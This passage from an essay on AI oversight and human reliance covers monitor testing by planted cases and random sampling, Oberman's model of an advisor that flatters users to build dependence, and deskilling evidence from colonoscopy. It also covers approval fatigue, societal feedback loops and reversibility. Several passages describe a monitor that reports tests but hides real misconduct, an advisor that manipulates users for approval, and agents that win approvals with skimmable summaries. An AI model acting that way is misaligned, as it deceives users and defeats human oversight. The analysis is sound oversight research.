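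Planted cases can also fail if the monitor recognises them, because a misaligned monitor might report the tests and stay silent about real misconduct. Real past incidents are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. People should write or choose at least some of the cases, because an AI writing them may leave out the kinds of fault that it and the monitor both overlook.

Nobody can plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. To look for unforeseen faults, people can read a random sample of the records that the monitor has cleared. If they read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, the rate of missed faults is probably below 1 in 1,000. But 9.2 million records could still contain about 9,000 missed faults, so random sampling is a weak safeguard against rare and serious misconduct by an AI agent. It works better for structural harm, which tends to affect many people. A harm that reached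 one person in 50 would affect about 60 people in a random survey of 3,000, and interviewers could find them without AI if they asked the right questions.

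## Growing reliance on AI advice

A survey that uses no AI is a fallback only while someone still knows how to run it and would trust its results over the AI's. People can lose that skill, or stop using it, even if no company hides data and the AI works properly. A ministry economist who has accepted a model's estimates for five years may no longer be able to produce one unaided. A colleague may still know how but have stopped doing so because the model is nearly always right. If an update then makes the model worse, neither is likely to notice.

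Relying on good advice is often sensible. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the scan-reading workload by 44 per cent. People can also rely on AI too little. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, although the model alone scored 92 per cent. Reliance threatens society's ability to correct AI harms when people could no longer stop relying on AI if they needed to.

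### How an advisor can build reliance

An AI system that can only talk seems safe, because people are free to ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that this freedom can fade over a long relationship. A driver who asks an assistant for directions checks them at first, then stops checking, and a year later could not find the way alone. Oberman turns this into a mathematical model that runs in rounds:

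1. **Action:** The person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. The share of behaviour that follows the advice is ε, so at ε = 0.3 the advice decides three actions in ten.
2. **Change in reliance:** Some messages raise ε. A message of strength η closes that fraction of the gap between ε and 1, while disuse lowers ε by a fraction δ. The next value is (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).
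3. **Reward:** The advisor earns the user's approval. Users who already defer to it question the same answer less and rate it higher, which adds a bonus of α × ε.
4. **Choice:** The advisor can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a more flattering one that builds reliance but costs c in approval now.

The flattering message brings the advisor a loss now in exchange for approval later, so whether it benefits the advisor overall depends on how much the advisor values later approval. If a point of approval in the next round is worth γ points today, the message can produce a net gain only when γ is above c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

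In Oberman's worked case, c = 0.1, η = 0.01, α = 1, δ = 0 and γ = 0.95. The threshold for γ is 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.91, so this advisor is patient enough to gain from flattery if the session is long enough. Starting from no reliance, one flattering message loses 0.1 immediately and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, until a reset wipes the advisor's memory and returns ε to zero. In a session of 15 rounds, the gains over the 14 later rounds total 0.097 after discounting, so the best strategy is always to give the helpful answer. In a session of 16 rounds, the gains total 0.102, which is more than the initial loss.

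That switch is sharp, but its effect at 16 rounds is tiny. Oberman's formulas give these results for longer sessions:

| Rounds before a reset | Reliance-building messages | Share of behaviour that follows the advice by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 27 | 24% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

With no reset and γ = 0.99, the advisor would stop only at about 90 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and are not evidence that 15-message chats are safe. But the same advisor with the same reward behaves differently when its memory is longer, so a developer who tests a model only in short sessions could miss the problem.

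### What the model leaves out

People in the model cannot choose how much they rely on the advisor. In the worked case, both the helpful answer and the flattering one steer the person from a hard task they value towards an easy one they don't, yet the person's trust never falls. Real users who get bad results may become more careful or switch products. They can also use advice without obeying it. A driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route, but Oberman leaves that response out.

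The model also describes an advisor that plans perfectly for long-term approval, but this is not evidence that current chatbots do so. Something similar could happen without planning if companies keep the versions of a chatbot that users rate highly and return to.

*Who's in Charge?*, the study mentioned in the first section, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but at a service with ten million conversations a day, that could still mean thousands daily.

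This fits Oberman's assumption that approval and reliance rise together, but it also means the model may be too optimistic. Oberman assumes that building reliance lowers the advisor's approval at first. If users like flattery immediately, the advisor has no lost approval to regain, and even a reset after every few messages would not remove the incentive. The ratings cannot settle this, because they come from users who chose to rate and do not measure whether those users later relied on Claude more.

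### Caps and resets

In Oberman's model, conversations after launch change an AI advisor's influence, so a developer who measures low influence at launch can't conclude that the product is safe.

A cap on reliance works better if the advisor cannot shift it. An agency could, for example, require officials to decide one case in five before they see any advice, which would keep ε at or below 0.8. Such a cap limits how much control people lose, but the advisor still gains from building reliance up to the cap. The cap also can't undo past decisions. If the cap is 5 per cent and the advisor recommends the same irreversible mistake in every round, there is a 92 per cent chance that the person will have made it after 50 rounds.

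A memory reset can remove the incentive to build reliance if it comes soon enough. But it does not limit influence within a session, which may be large if the user trusts the AI from the start or rapport builds quickly. It also deletes useful information, such as a patient's medical history. In Oberman's model, neither a reset nor a cap restores lost skill, because the model treats what people can do unaided as fixed. Oberman also points out that the officials who would enforce a cap are likely to use AI themselves.

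### Doctors who worked with and without AI

Colonoscopy offers one of the few direct measures of how well people work without AI after getting used to it. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using it routinely. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study covered 795 colonoscopies before and 648 after, so the true fall could plausibly be from under 2 to over 10 percentage points. The doctors were very experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet.

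The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. Sánchez also treats the result as a signal that needs testing, and says it does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

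A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
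|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while using AI. Of the six experienced doctors, three did better after using AI than before, and three did worse.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian data on experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall of about 5 points, close to the 6 points in Poland. Among the less experienced doctors, two years of extra practice could have hidden a loss. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably lost some attention but kept most of their ability, which would make the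 problem easier to reverse.

Care can improve overall even if doctors become less skilled at working without AI. One trial that Sánchez describes found that AI raised adenoma detection by 14.4 percentage points. If a hospital gained that much with AI and lost 6 points without it, it would detect adenomas in more patients overall once it used AI in about 30 per cent of colonoscopies. The lost skill would harm patients mainly when the system was switched off or had a fault that doctors didn't notice.

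### People who approve what agents do

People who supervise AI agents have to stay alert while the agent does the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this supervision weakens the skills it requires. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops paying attention to the requests, which they call approval fatigue. In one study they cite, experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The underlying problem, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that operators get less practice as machines become more capable, which leaves them less prepared for rare emergencies.

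Tired supervisors can also make future agents harder to supervise. If developers count approvals as successes in training, an agent that writes confident, easily skimmed summaries will tend to get approvals from people who no longer read closely. The next version may then write more of these summaries. This resembles Oberman's mechanism but doesn't require a patient advisor, because the developers' own training process selects for such summaries.

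Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents may improve faster than people adjust. Both the objection and the reply are partly guesswork. The paper argues its position from earlier studies and users' own accounts, and has no new data that follow the same supervisors over time.

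Organisations could collect such data by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. In the test of Consult, the UK government's tool for sorting consultation responses, reviewers left the tool's labels unchanged for 60 per cent of the answers. If that share rose to 90 per cent over several consultations, the tool might have improved or the reviewers might have stopped checking. Planting 50 wrong labels and counting how many the reviewers correct would help show which.

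### Good and bad reasoning that feed themselves

People also need judgement to choose their AI tools, so losing it could make their next choice worse. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) argues that both good and bad reasoning reinforce themselves. A well-informed society can recognise and adopt better tools, while a misinformed one may reject them. Its historical examples are the Scientific Revolution, and cults that cut members off from relatives who ask questions.

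AI adds new feedback loops. Text that models write becomes training data for later models, so errors can carry over to them. Early AI products also shape what users expect, and therefore what companies can sell.

Forethought accepts that some forces limit distortion. Spreading it has always taken human effort, and people who learn that a source is unreliable trust it less and find other ways to check. But AI can spread distortions with little human effort, while people adapt no faster than before. Forethought therefore thinks it "decently likely" that reasoning will become much better or much worse than it has ever been. At the good extreme, deceiving people would be difficult and anyone could use specialist knowledge. At the bad extreme, people would live in bubbles of AI-filtered information, and companies and states with a lot of computing power could easily distract them from anything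 inconvenient. Even the powerful might understand the world less well, because their own models would be trained on the same distorted information.

But self-reinforcement can level off before it reaches an extreme. Suppose people's judgement improves by 1 point, and this helps them choose tools that add another half a point, then a quarter, and so on. The total gain approaches 2 points. If each gain were instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the gains would keep growing until something else stopped them. Losses would behave the same way. Forethought gives a good reason to care about which tools people adopt first, but it does not estimate how strong the feedback is, so its argument is weak evidence of how likely either extreme is.

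### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that a society would slide into dependence without resisting. Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, for describing feedback that makes the decline worse but hardly any that would slow it. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Psychologists also find that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to restore it, a response called reactance.

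Jedlička expects that such reactions could redirect AI before it reaches its most advanced forms, and calls that turning point a "social singularity". But Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. A government that suppresses a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. People whose incomes depend on AI may form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. The critique gives reasons to expect a rougher path, but it doesn't show that people would correct the harm in time.

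People also seem more likely to resist some harms than others. A screenwriter knows when a studio replaces writers with AI, but someone who has slowly stopped questioning an assistant's advice may feel no loss at all. The ratings of Claude conversations suggest that some people enjoy the interactions that weaken their judgement. Public pressure can also make an AI system harder to withdraw, as when users' protests brought GPT-4o back for a while.

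### Keeping human judgement in use

One way for experts to preserve their judgement is to change how they use AI advice. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that people should weigh an AI system's answer alongside their own reasons rather than let it replace them. Lange thinks they should usually defer to a system with a proven record, but hold back if the question is outside the field in which others have tested it, if the system has shown a bias, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if they know something the system probably did not consider.

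An official can help to catch an AI system's errors even when the system is far more accurate. Suppose the two judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The system gets 50 wrong, the official gets 200 wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 230 cases, and the system will be right on 190 of those, so an official who overruled it every time would make the decisions less accurate. But the other 40 disagreements are cases the system got wrong, so a second expert who examined only the 230 disagreements could find most of the system's 50 errors.

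This works only if the official decides first. Someone who has already seen the AI's answer may just agree with it, and the experiments on deliberation found that AI can also persuade people to change their views. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Doing this for every case would take about as long as working without AI, but an agency could do it for a random tenth of cases. Patients or claimants would lose nothing, since the AI would still check each decision before it took effect.

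Nobody knows how much unaided practice people need to keep their skills. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, but their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, practice alone did not prevent it. Besides providing practice, organisations would have to measure how well people perform unaided and tell them when they are getting worse.

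### Switching the AI off

Skilled staff may still be unable to take over because there are too few of them. Imagine a benefits agency that decides 10,000 claims a day with AI. Its 50 officials could each decide 20 a day without it. If the agency switched the AI off, it could decide only 1,000 claims a day, and the other 9,000 would join a queue. A practice day without AI would reveal this before an emergency. The agency could then decide which claims come first, write simpler rules for the rest, and arrange to borrow staff.

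Delegating decisions to AI need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The benefits agency can legally switch off its AI but has no replacement. Buying another company's model would end its dependence on its current supplier but not on AI, and the new model might share some of the old one's errors.

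*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that the cost of rebuilding human expertise will eventually make it impractical to reverse reliance on AI. Experts leave when nobody uses their work, and funding to train new ones competes with more urgent problems. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. Those dates depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about any real institution. The argument about cost is more convincing, because an agency that saves money with AI has little reason to pay for skills it hopes never to need. Sahoo proposes protected budgets and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions themselves.

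Delegation to AI is probably easiest to reverse in the first generation of users. The doctors in both colonoscopy studies had learned to find polyps before they used AI, so the results provide little evidence about people who train with it from the first day. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these people may never develop the skill. If an agency has 100 experts who learned without AI and five retire each year, it will have 50 after ten years and none left to teach the work after twenty. It would be much easier to have each new recruit work without AI for a few months while those experts are still there to teach than to rebuild the skill later.
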